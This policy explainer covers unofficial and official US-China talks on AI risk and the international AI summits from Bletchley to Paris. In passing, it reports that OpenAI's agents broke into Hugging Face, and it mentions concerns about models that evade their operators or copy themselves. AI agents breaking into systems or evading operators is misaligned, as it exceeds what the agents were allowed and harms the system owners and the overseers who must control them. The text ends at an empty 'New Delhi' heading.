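The guide adapts three ways for a facilitator to keep the conversation useful from a handbook on Track 2 talks. The facilitator can supply a fact or research finding the group lacks, explain what one participant seems to mean when another has misunderstood, or point out how the meeting itself is going. In one dialogue in the handbook, each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. The facilitator pointed this out, which broke the deadlock.

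When the full group is stuck, a smaller working group may do better. Its members can have the right expertise, and some may have more in common with each other than with their own delegations. The guide's example is a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared experience gives them a reason to trust one another.

The Thailand series used role-play to move its Chinese participants beyond broad principles. In one exercise, an algorithm failed and an invented country's weapon hit a plane, killing another country's pilot. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the army responsible could prove how it had tested the weapon. A former US official who took part told DefenseScoop, on condition of anonymity, that this was an eye-opener for the Chinese. The group then began to discuss how a country might credibly investigate such an accident when neither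 side would let the other's investigators in.

Candour has drawbacks. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level", and when the Americans objected, he asked whether the result would be one dead American. He may have been joking. The former official called the participant a "Chinese official", which shows how blurred the line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 can be.

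Guest and colleagues also want participants to trust one another personally, but their governments don't need to. Edelman told Hass on the Brookings podcast that their dialogue had relied on mutual interest to keep going, because neither government trusted the other on these issues. This is encouraging for organisers, who can help participants build personal trust, for example by arranging dinners, but can't repair relations between Washington and Beijing.

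### The readout and the report to governments

A published readout can show that experts in both countries are worried about the same danger. Guest and colleagues think this matters because each side may refuse to adopt a safety measure if it believes the other never will. A readout can also recommend specific policies, as the one from the 1975 genetics conference did, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted those recommendations. The conference had invited journalists, and its main organiser thought their presence protected it from looking like a secretive meeting of scientists. An anonymous readout will attract less attention, but it can still describe what kinds of people attended.

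According to the guide, most of the influence will probably come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. The American team in the Thailand series met Pentagon officials before leaving and arranged to meet them again afterwards. The former official also described informally debriefing old colleagues "over a beer", and could only hope the Chinese did the same. He assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but he did not mind because an intelligence officer's report might reach Beijing faster.

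A former official who joins unofficial talks may need to report the results to people other than old colleagues. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* lists nine US bodies with a role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy about their risks. China has a similar problem. Participants should therefore agree before the meeting which official will receive their report, and send a short written version to the other offices that would have to act on it. The report must respect the group's confidentiality agreement and the laws on private contact with foreign governments.

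Talks can also replace action. A government can point to a dialogue as proof that it is dealing with AI risk, and participants can enjoy the meetings without asking whether anything has changed. In early 2025, Concordia AI expected that moving from Track 2 talks to concrete cooperation might be difficult. In a 2026 commentary, Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the Chinese side of the Brookings talks, said that IDAIS and other Track 2 groups had already discussed many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacle was now political. If so, another technical meeting on those questions will not help much. One safeguard is to decide at the start what the group will produce and by when, and to end the series if the group doesn't deliver it.

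### Three ways to do harm

Guest and colleagues warn that a dialogue about dangerous AI may leave people more interested in having powerful AI than in making it safe. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is also an argument that AI will be very powerful, and some listeners remember only that part. In their guide, they recommend keeping the discussion on safety and spending little time on military uses, which encourage people to think about winning. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of what the Brookings-Tsinghua and Thailand groups do. Those groups have a good reason to ignore it, since they want to prevent military accidents. They can reduce the risk of encouraging interest in powerful AI by discussing what happens when a weapon fails without discussing its capabilities.

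A dialogue can also damage the standing of the people who attend. Critics at home may accuse them of helping an adversary, and officials may think they are conducting foreign policy without permission. Either would weaken the people most concerned about safety. Organisers can answer that rivals have often cooperated against shared dangers. The guide also advises them to invite people from other countries and people with differing views of China and the US, to make clear that participants speak only for themselves, and to keep the conversation on AI. Inviting a few hawks is probably the most useful of these steps, because critics will find it harder to dismiss a meeting that people who share their views attended.

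The third danger is that technical knowledge will spread. This could speed up AI development and put dangerous systems within reach of more countries and groups, and employers who fear it may not let their staff attend. The guide recommends clear rules against sharing technical details, careful selection of participants, a focus on concepts and an agenda of safer topics. Organisers could also leave out researchers who work on the most advanced systems, but that would worsen the shortage of technical people. Guest and colleagues think the danger is small, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can publish it. This argument is weaker for labs that now keep their best methods secret, so those labs should brief their staff before they travel.

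### Is deniability worth having?

Hass has heard people inside and outside government doubt that unofficial experts can achieve much. When he raised this with Edelman, Edelman replied that experts can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while the governments remain free to disown the result. He added that officials have no time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study of every question. In his view, an unofficial (Track 2) group can never claim better access than official negotiators, but it can offer them ideas they would not otherwise have had. Brookings says its own dialogue has explored new issues before governments had fully developed their positions.

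The case for unofficial talks is strongest on questions that would embarrass an official. A serving American general could hardly work through a scenario with Chinese officers in which one of his military's weapons kills a foreign pilot by mistake, but a retired general can. If the exercise produces a useful rule for investigating accidents, the Pentagon can adopt it without admitting anything.

But China has less deniability than the United States. Washington can plausibly say that a retired general speaks for himself, but fewer people will believe Beijing when it says the same of a Tsinghua professor, so the professor has to be more careful. The Americans may therefore reveal more of their thinking than they learn about China's.

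Deniability also makes the results hard to check. The former official told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also says that Track 2 statements have informed official negotiations. Many of the people who defend Track 2 take part in it, so they know the process best but also have a reason to think well of it. For example, Scott Singer, who writes on US-China AI relations for the Carnegie Endowment, also convenes such talks, according to the author note in Singer and Munga (2026).

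The events of 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. In May, Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the Brookings talks, publicly called for joint or parallel exercises, work on terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Four months later, Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. The idea may have reached them through the unofficial talks, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, which gave both governments a separate reason to want such a channel.

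In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and wants narrow talks backed by tighter export controls. If he is right, a good idea from a Track 2 meeting will still fail in official talks, even if deniability helped the experts develop it. Unofficial talks are cheap enough to be worth holding anyway, provided that neither government delays its own safety measures while waiting for the results.

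## Preparing official talks: the United States and China

Officials can commit their governments, so they have more to settle before a meeting than experts in unofficial talks. Their leaders first have to give them a mandate, which is an instruction to hold talks on a rough subject. Each government then names a lead agency. The two agencies agree on an agenda, check that they mean the same things by its main terms, and choose a first result that both can deliver. They also need to discuss what each will tell the public afterwards. The United States and China have attempted these preparations for talks on AI under both Biden and Trump, but left out steps each time.

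### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi first authorized the talks in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva six months later. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, supported by the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries for science and industry.

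The Americans came for a specialist discussion but met diplomats whose main job was relations with the United States. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady those relations, much as it had used climate talks. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no joint work.

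Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast, because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Geopolitechs viewed the calm discussion between rivals more favorably, as a meaningful step. Both can be right, since a first meeting can be polite and still waste its mandate. Hass helped run Xi's 2015 state visit to Washington, so he is judging the preparation more than the mood. The two sides could also have avoided the mismatch between their delegations by naming their lead agencies a month or two ahead, so that each could send people with the same jobs as their counterparts.

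In November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks for this. The link is plausible but hard to establish, because the Brookings-Tsinghua group had already reached the same conclusion and the governments have not published a record of how they agreed on the wording.

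The nuclear understanding was a good first deliverable because it required no inspectors and no concessions, since neither side had announced a plan to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. For the same reasons, it didn't change much. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but barely addresses AI systems that gather or filter the information on which a leader bases that decision. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, has proposed filling that gap with detailed controls and red lines that both countries could accept, since he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He also wants to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

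### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in mid-May 2026, but they gave their officials an unclear mandate. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a government-to-government dialogue, but did not describe its scope. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was hard to impose them while the two countries were competing.

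Bessent wanted something more specific, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety, according to Concordia AI. China also worries about non-state actors, so planners could have built an agenda around that shared concern, but officials would have had to meet early.

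Those meetings came late. Bessent had said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, which meant mid-July at the latest. On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two governments were instead planning them for September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Hass had argued that the presidents' next meeting would work as a deadline, since neither would want to arrive with nothing to show. The deadline did produce a result, but it also encouraged officials to leave the work until the end.

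### Washington, September 2026

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. A few days later, the presidents agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue, but the governments had not publicly defined an incident, and they gave the dialogue different names.

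The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

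Trump said that Xi had seemed to like the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". The reply skilfully avoids an argument by neither contradicting Trump nor adopting his term.

The difference in names becomes a problem only when somebody writes a rule. If the two countries agreed to keep "SI" under human control, an American could take the term to cover every model in use, while a Chinese official could take it in its older sense, which covers only systems that do not exist yet. The negotiators can keep both names if they attach a list of the systems they mean.

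Vague terms can undermine an agreement, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the talks as a fellow at GovAI, a research organisation. In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyber attacks "with the intent of" helping its companies compete. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so nobody could enforce the promise, and it did not last long. Kimmel sees the same problem in Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI. An American may take this to mean that the technology is safe for its users, while a Chinese official may also mean that it is free of foreign influence.

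### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange testing practices and discuss how to keep the technology subject to human judgement. He also warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

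Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI only in Xi's statement that the two countries should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a more definite agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

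Bessent gave two versions of this agreement in the same interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. China's published account mentions neither. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with both, but it was about AI in general. Until Beijing confirms the wording, the agreement rests on Bessent's account, and military planners in either country could not use it to decide what is allowed.

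| Round | American account | Chinese account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive"; raised concerns about misuse, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; objected to US restrictions | Geopolitechs |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement by 19 May; Bessent spoke of a protocol on non-state actors | A government-to-government dialogue, with no stated scope | Geopolitechs |
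| Washington, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue", to meet by November; an "SI" incident channel | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November; an AI incident channel | Berkowitz; Xinhua |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Xi: AI under human control; nothing on military use | AsiaOne; Xinhua |

In its public accounts, each side has left out whatever mattered mainly to the other. Negotiators can limit this by agreeing, preferably before the leaders meet, on one sentence that both governments will publish word for word, as they nearly did in September. By 20 November, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting had been out for a day. The United States had still not published its own, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

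It is unclear whether officials have held a proper working session. Both governments promised a "next" exchange in November, which implies an earlier one. China's commerce ministry has described an AI session within a round of trade talks as the first dialogue. If it meant Bessent's meetings before the Washington summit, that would explain the word "next". But neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a separate session in Shenzhen, so the November exchange may have been only part of the presidents' conversation. They met for about an hour and also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss.

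Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The publicly expected topics are tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Officials who want an AI result from Miami would do best to ask for a small one, such as a date for a working session, the names of the lead agencies and agreed wording for the sentence on military decisions.

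### Finding topics in each country's documents

Negotiators can look for an agenda in what each country already says to its domestic audience. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of it diverged.

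| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Poor performance in new conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
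| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The United States and China overlap most on subjects such as transparency, which each country can improve for its own users without the other. Security officials have more need to discuss dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons, but Chinese evaluators tended to treat the subject as a kind of forbidden content. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested whether models would discuss hazardous chemicals, and put this in the same category as gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find online. Two delegations could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run tests that measure different things.

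The study is also becoming dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently different readers labelled the passages. A more basic limitation is that two governments can describe a danger in the same words and still refuse to work on it together.

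### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the second was six people involved in Track 2 talks or AI safety.

Both groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable, but they disagreed about feasibility. The former officials rated only two topics above 50%. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The Track 2 and AI safety group was more hopeful about almost every topic, and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

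- the use of current or near-future models to help make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

With groups this small, one person can change the ranking of topics. If one former official had rated a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the officials through his own professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group is representative of its field. None of the former officials was Chinese, which is a serious gap in a poll about what two governments can agree on. Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

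The disagreement between the groups is still informative because it fits their experience. Former officials have watched talks collapse for reasons unrelated to their subject. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Track 2 participants meet colleagues who have chosen to come and can speak more freely. Former officials are probably better judges of whether talks will survive a crisis, while Track 2 participants may know more about which technical problems the two countries could solve if talks continue.

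Kimmel suggests that the US government could also publicly ask outsiders for input, as it did after the May summit when it invited comments on a new US-China Board of Trade. For AI, it could ask which safety work will fail unless the other country takes part. This would take little effort and could reach scientists and company engineers whom a negotiator does not know, though Chinese officials would read the answers too.

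### Chinese views of the talks

Chinese scholars who write about the dialogue mostly support it, with conditions. Concordia AI collected several of their views around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and preferred narrow cooperation on risks that both countries clearly share. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world towards effective rules. This argument does not fit easily with Beijing's official preference for the UN.

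Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set out the most detailed conditions. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models, but on equal terms. She thinks China would refuse to be "folded passively" into a system of rules that Washington alone defines. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

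Kimmel cites a recent, harsher commentary in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade", in effect using safety as an excuse to hold China back. Others say Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

State media have a political reason to write this, but American officials sometimes connect the two subjects. In the interview where he announced the agreement on military decisions, Bessent also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. A Chinese official who heard both statements could reasonably wonder whether the United States would ever consider a Chinese model safe enough. American negotiators could weaken the charge by proposing only tests that they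 would also accept for American models.

### Chip controls

US export controls limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and Chinese negotiators have raised the issue in the talks since Geneva. The economic channel, the Board of Trade, deals with "non-sensitive goods", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. That appears to exclude both chips and AI, so the AI dialogue is one of the few regular meetings where Chinese officials can bring up the controls.

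On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in other countries. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. China threatened countermeasures, which could include using its control of minerals that chip-makers need.

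Bessent is in an awkward position because he speaks for the United States on the AI dialogue and handles the trade negotiations, while his department helped draft the latest curbs. He has also publicly disagreed with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions. A Chinese negotiator may therefore hope to exchange a concession on AI safety for one on chips, or doubt that Bessent can deliver it.

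Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the United States should refuse to loosen export controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures. He reasons that a government that adopts such measures only as a favour to a rival will adopt them half-heartedly, and that the work is too hard to succeed that way. If Chinese officials want only looser controls, he would walk away from the talks. Kimmel also wants to leave export controls to the economic channels. Both are right to want the two issues kept apart, but this is hard while the same people run both sets of talks. A separate lead official for AI safety, with no authority over trade, could at least say truthfully that she cannot offer concessions on chips.

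### What the talks can achieve

Kimmel would start with a working group on one or two shared threats, probably terrorists' use of AI to make weapons. The group would first exchange information that is easy to share, then move on to technical cooperation if that went well. This approach has the best chance of surviving a bad year in relations, and Xiao's preference for narrow work suggests it could find support in Beijing. But loss of control, the danger that worries many AI scientists most, was not among the top four topics in his poll. If officials choose only the easiest topics, they may never address it.

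Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and talks would help both do this better. The two countries could compare methods of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. Sharing some methods would also make a rival's models more capable, so he would weigh that against the gain in safety. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

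The proposal does not require trust. If Chinese officials said they took a danger seriously, the Americans could not just take their word for it, but a detailed conversation would show whether the officials had thought about the danger. That would be useful because a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will tend to assume there are none. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough. It works only while safety serves each country's self-interest, which may no longer be true if one country has to delay a powerful model while the other catches up.

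Kimmel describes one proposal for a treaty, Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their computing power and pause the training of new AI systems by 2029. He doubts that China would accept the necessary inspections, and thinks it might see the plan as a covert way to contain it. He compares this to nuclear arms control, where China appears to be building towards parity before it will negotiate limits. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, also calls an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If a treaty does prove necessary, the two countries will first need agreed definitions and ways to compare tests. Modest talks can produce both.

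Sceptics of Beijing think China wants talks because they delay American action. After Shenzhen, Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said the year's summits had achieved the Communist Party's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". In May, *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argued that Xi was buying time and hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

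The record gives them some support. Six months after the Beijing summit, the dialogue had produced only three names for itself and an unfinished channel. But the United States also missed its own timetable, and Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. The Shenzhen meeting did not stop Washington from tightening its chip rules that week. Talks delay American action only if American leaders let them, which is a reason to keep domestic safety measures out of the negotiations.

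A working session would help show whether the sceptics are right. American officials could ask which Chinese developers test their models for help with biological weapons, who checks the results, and what result would stop a release. Vague answers at two or three meetings in a row would support the sceptics. The Americans should also prepare their own answers. The last question will be hard for them because no US law requires a company to give the government access to a model before release.

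## Negotiating at international AI summits

At an AI summit, dozens of governments have to sign the same text or publicly refuse. When only two governments disagree about a word, each can publish its own version, as Washington and Beijing did with "super intelligence". Four AI summits have ended with a joint text: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. None of these texts is a treaty, so signing one is a political promise that no court can enforce.

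### How a summit text is made

The host begins by choosing a theme. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the theme had largely followed each host's national priorities. Their group includes Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on Bletchley and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. They know the procedure well, but some of them are judging their own work when they call the early summits a success.

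The host also decides whom to invite, because the summits have no fixed membership. A small group can agree on more, but the countries left out have little reason to follow what it agrees.

The sherpas then negotiate the text, usually from the host's draft. If two delegations want different words, the drafters leave both in square brackets. For example, a draft might include "Developers [shall] [should] test their most capable models before release." One side might accept "should" in return for a deadline. If the sherpas can't agree, they pass the sentence to ministers or delete it. Most quick ways to remove a bracket, such as using a softer verb or adding "where appropriate", weaken the text. Governments rarely publish their drafts, so outsiders mostly have to compare the final text with what the host asked for.

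Sherpas bargain over more than AI. Matt Clifford, one of Britain's two sherpas for the Bletchley summit, said in a ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, that he started with a narrow idea of what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return. He then found that AI was only a small part of Britain's dealings with each country and company. For example, some of the technology companies he needed were unhappy about Britain's online safety bill.

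A scientific report can give negotiators a shared set of facts. At Bletchley, the British government supplied its own paper on frontier AI, which sceptical delegates could treat as British opinion. Yoshua Bengio then led an international report, with an interim version for the Seoul summit and a full one for Paris, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Governments can still ignore the evidence. They agreed on less about catastrophic risk in Paris than at Bletchley, even though they had more evidence by then.

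Hosts keep some bargaining for smaller closed sessions. At Bletchley, ministers from every delegation met on the first day. A smaller group of leaders met on the second and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. A host can also publish a chair's summary on its own authority, as the UK Government did with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A sherpa who can't get a sentence into the declaration can ask the host to put it in the summary, but the other governments will not have agreed to it.

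Shortly before the leaders arrive, the host needs to know which countries will refuse to sign the joint statement. It can then weaken the statement to win them over or leave it unchanged and accept a public refusal. The host also needs another country to agree to hold the next summit, which gives everyone a deadline for showing progress. At Seoul, for example, governments got AI companies to promise to present their safety frameworks at the next summit, in Paris.

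| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared it | Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, for the British prime minister | South Korea and Britain | Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy, with India as co-host | The Indian government |
| What the host wanted | A shared view of frontier risks and a process to continue the work | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Investment in French AI and wider access to the technology | A fairer share of AI's benefits and a larger role for India |
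| Who signed | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A smaller group of leaders, without China | 61 countries and regional blocs, without the US or UK | At first 86 countries, including the US, UK and China, and two organisations |
| What was dropped, softened or left out | A shared body to test models | Thresholds for unacceptable risk, left for later | A world AI organisation with binding standards | Any concrete commitment |

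### Bletchley Park and the invitation to China

Rishi Sunak's government announced Clifford and Black's appointment on 10 August 2023 (Reuters, *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit*, 2023). Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. He knew the AI industry, and Black had diplomatic experience from the G7 and the Brexit negotiations (Blavatnik School of Government, *Jonathan Black*). A host with so little time to prepare probably needs both kinds of experience.

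*On the UK Summit* lists five objectives that Clifford shared in September. Britain wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations, areas for joint safety research, and examples of the good that safe AI could do.

The guest list caused more trouble than the objectives. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported that Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, had written to urge him to reconsider China's invitation and work with allies instead. According to Clifford, the government's position was that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless China had at least been invited.

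Clifford and some of his colleagues travelled to Beijing, where he found himself "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI listed the same dangers that worried Western safety specialists, including AI systems that copy themselves or help with chemical or biological weapons. China was also keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend.

Britain limited what it needed from China by planning two layers of agreement. Clifford expected a "thin" global agreement and a thicker one among Western countries. On the first day, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China was not in the smaller group that agreed the statement on safety testing the next day. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister for science and technology, met the British technology secretary separately.

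Some people had opposed inviting China, and others had doubted that it would ever agree to a text. "Both were wrong," Sunak said in his closing remarks, according to Spectator Australia. Singer and Munga also judge that the invitation was correct, because addressing potentially catastrophic harms required China's involvement.

The invitation seems to have been a good decision, mainly because it had few drawbacks for Britain. The allies could still discuss testing without China, and Western diplomats can now remind Chinese officials that they signed a text about catastrophic risk. But the agreement may have depended a lot on its timing. Clifford thought China felt "very behind" in AI in late 2023 and so had a reason to engage. In an interview a few months later, he doubted that even this limited agreement would have been possible in May 2024. The Seoul summit took place that month, and China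 did not sign its declaration.

Britain did not get everything it wanted. Some officials had hoped that other countries would help strengthen Britain's AI taskforce so it could test models from around the world, according to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023). But at the summit Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced a separate American institute. Britain also proposed an international network of researchers modelled on the UN's climate panel. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, played down the idea, according to Edelman Global Advisory's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Bengio's report was a more modest version of the proposal.

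Critics thought the declaration was empty. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it at best a "rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI". Ciaran Martin, who ran a session at the summit, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that it had still moved the world forward on AI safety. The criticism of the text is fair, but the summit also led to a scientific report, two testing institutes and a second meeting.

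### Seoul

South Korea and Britain jointly organised the next summit and kept the Bletchley format. Ministers from the wider group met in person, and the smaller group of leaders met by video. The leaders added innovation and inclusivity to the theme of safety. They also called for more safety institutes and compatible national rules, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

China's missing signature on the Seoul Declaration is hard to interpret. The declaration came from the leaders' group, which did not include China in Seoul or at Bletchley. But China also did not sign the ministers' statement, although it attended their meeting. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, however, joined the voluntary safety commitments that AI developers made at the summit.

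The governments postponed the hardest question, which was how to define thresholds for severe risk and how to respond when a system crossed one. They agreed that they should do both. That agreement would have given the summit series a measurable task for Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

### Paris and the two refusals

France changed both the theme and the size of the summit. It expected more than 90 countries and divided the work into five streams, on public goods, jobs, culture, global governance, and trust and safety. Safety had been the reason for the first summit but was now part of one stream. Bouverot, who led the preparations, had also called for three large initiatives that a French commission had recommended:

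- a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest
- a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries
- a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

The statement did not establish the organisation. Its signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. France had more success attracting investment, with promises of more than €109 billion over the next few years. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the broad agenda made consensus much more difficult but helped France attract this investment.

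China signed the declaration at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused, and neither immediately explained why. A British spokesperson later told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. The clearest guide to the American position is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions earlier reports that the Americans had objected to the wording.

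Britain wanted more detail on governance and security, while the United States was wary of anything that might lead to regulation. If both governments meant what they said, France could hardly have satisfied them with the same edit. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns against reading the refusals as a simple division of the world into two camps.

John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, doubted the British explanation. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, he suggested that Britain wanted to align itself with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU did. He gets some support from Britain's decision a year later to endorse the New Delhi text, which the United States had also endorsed, even though it offered no more practical clarity on governance than the Paris one.

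The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might damage Britain's leading role in cooperation on AI, since Britain had started the summit series.

### New Delhi

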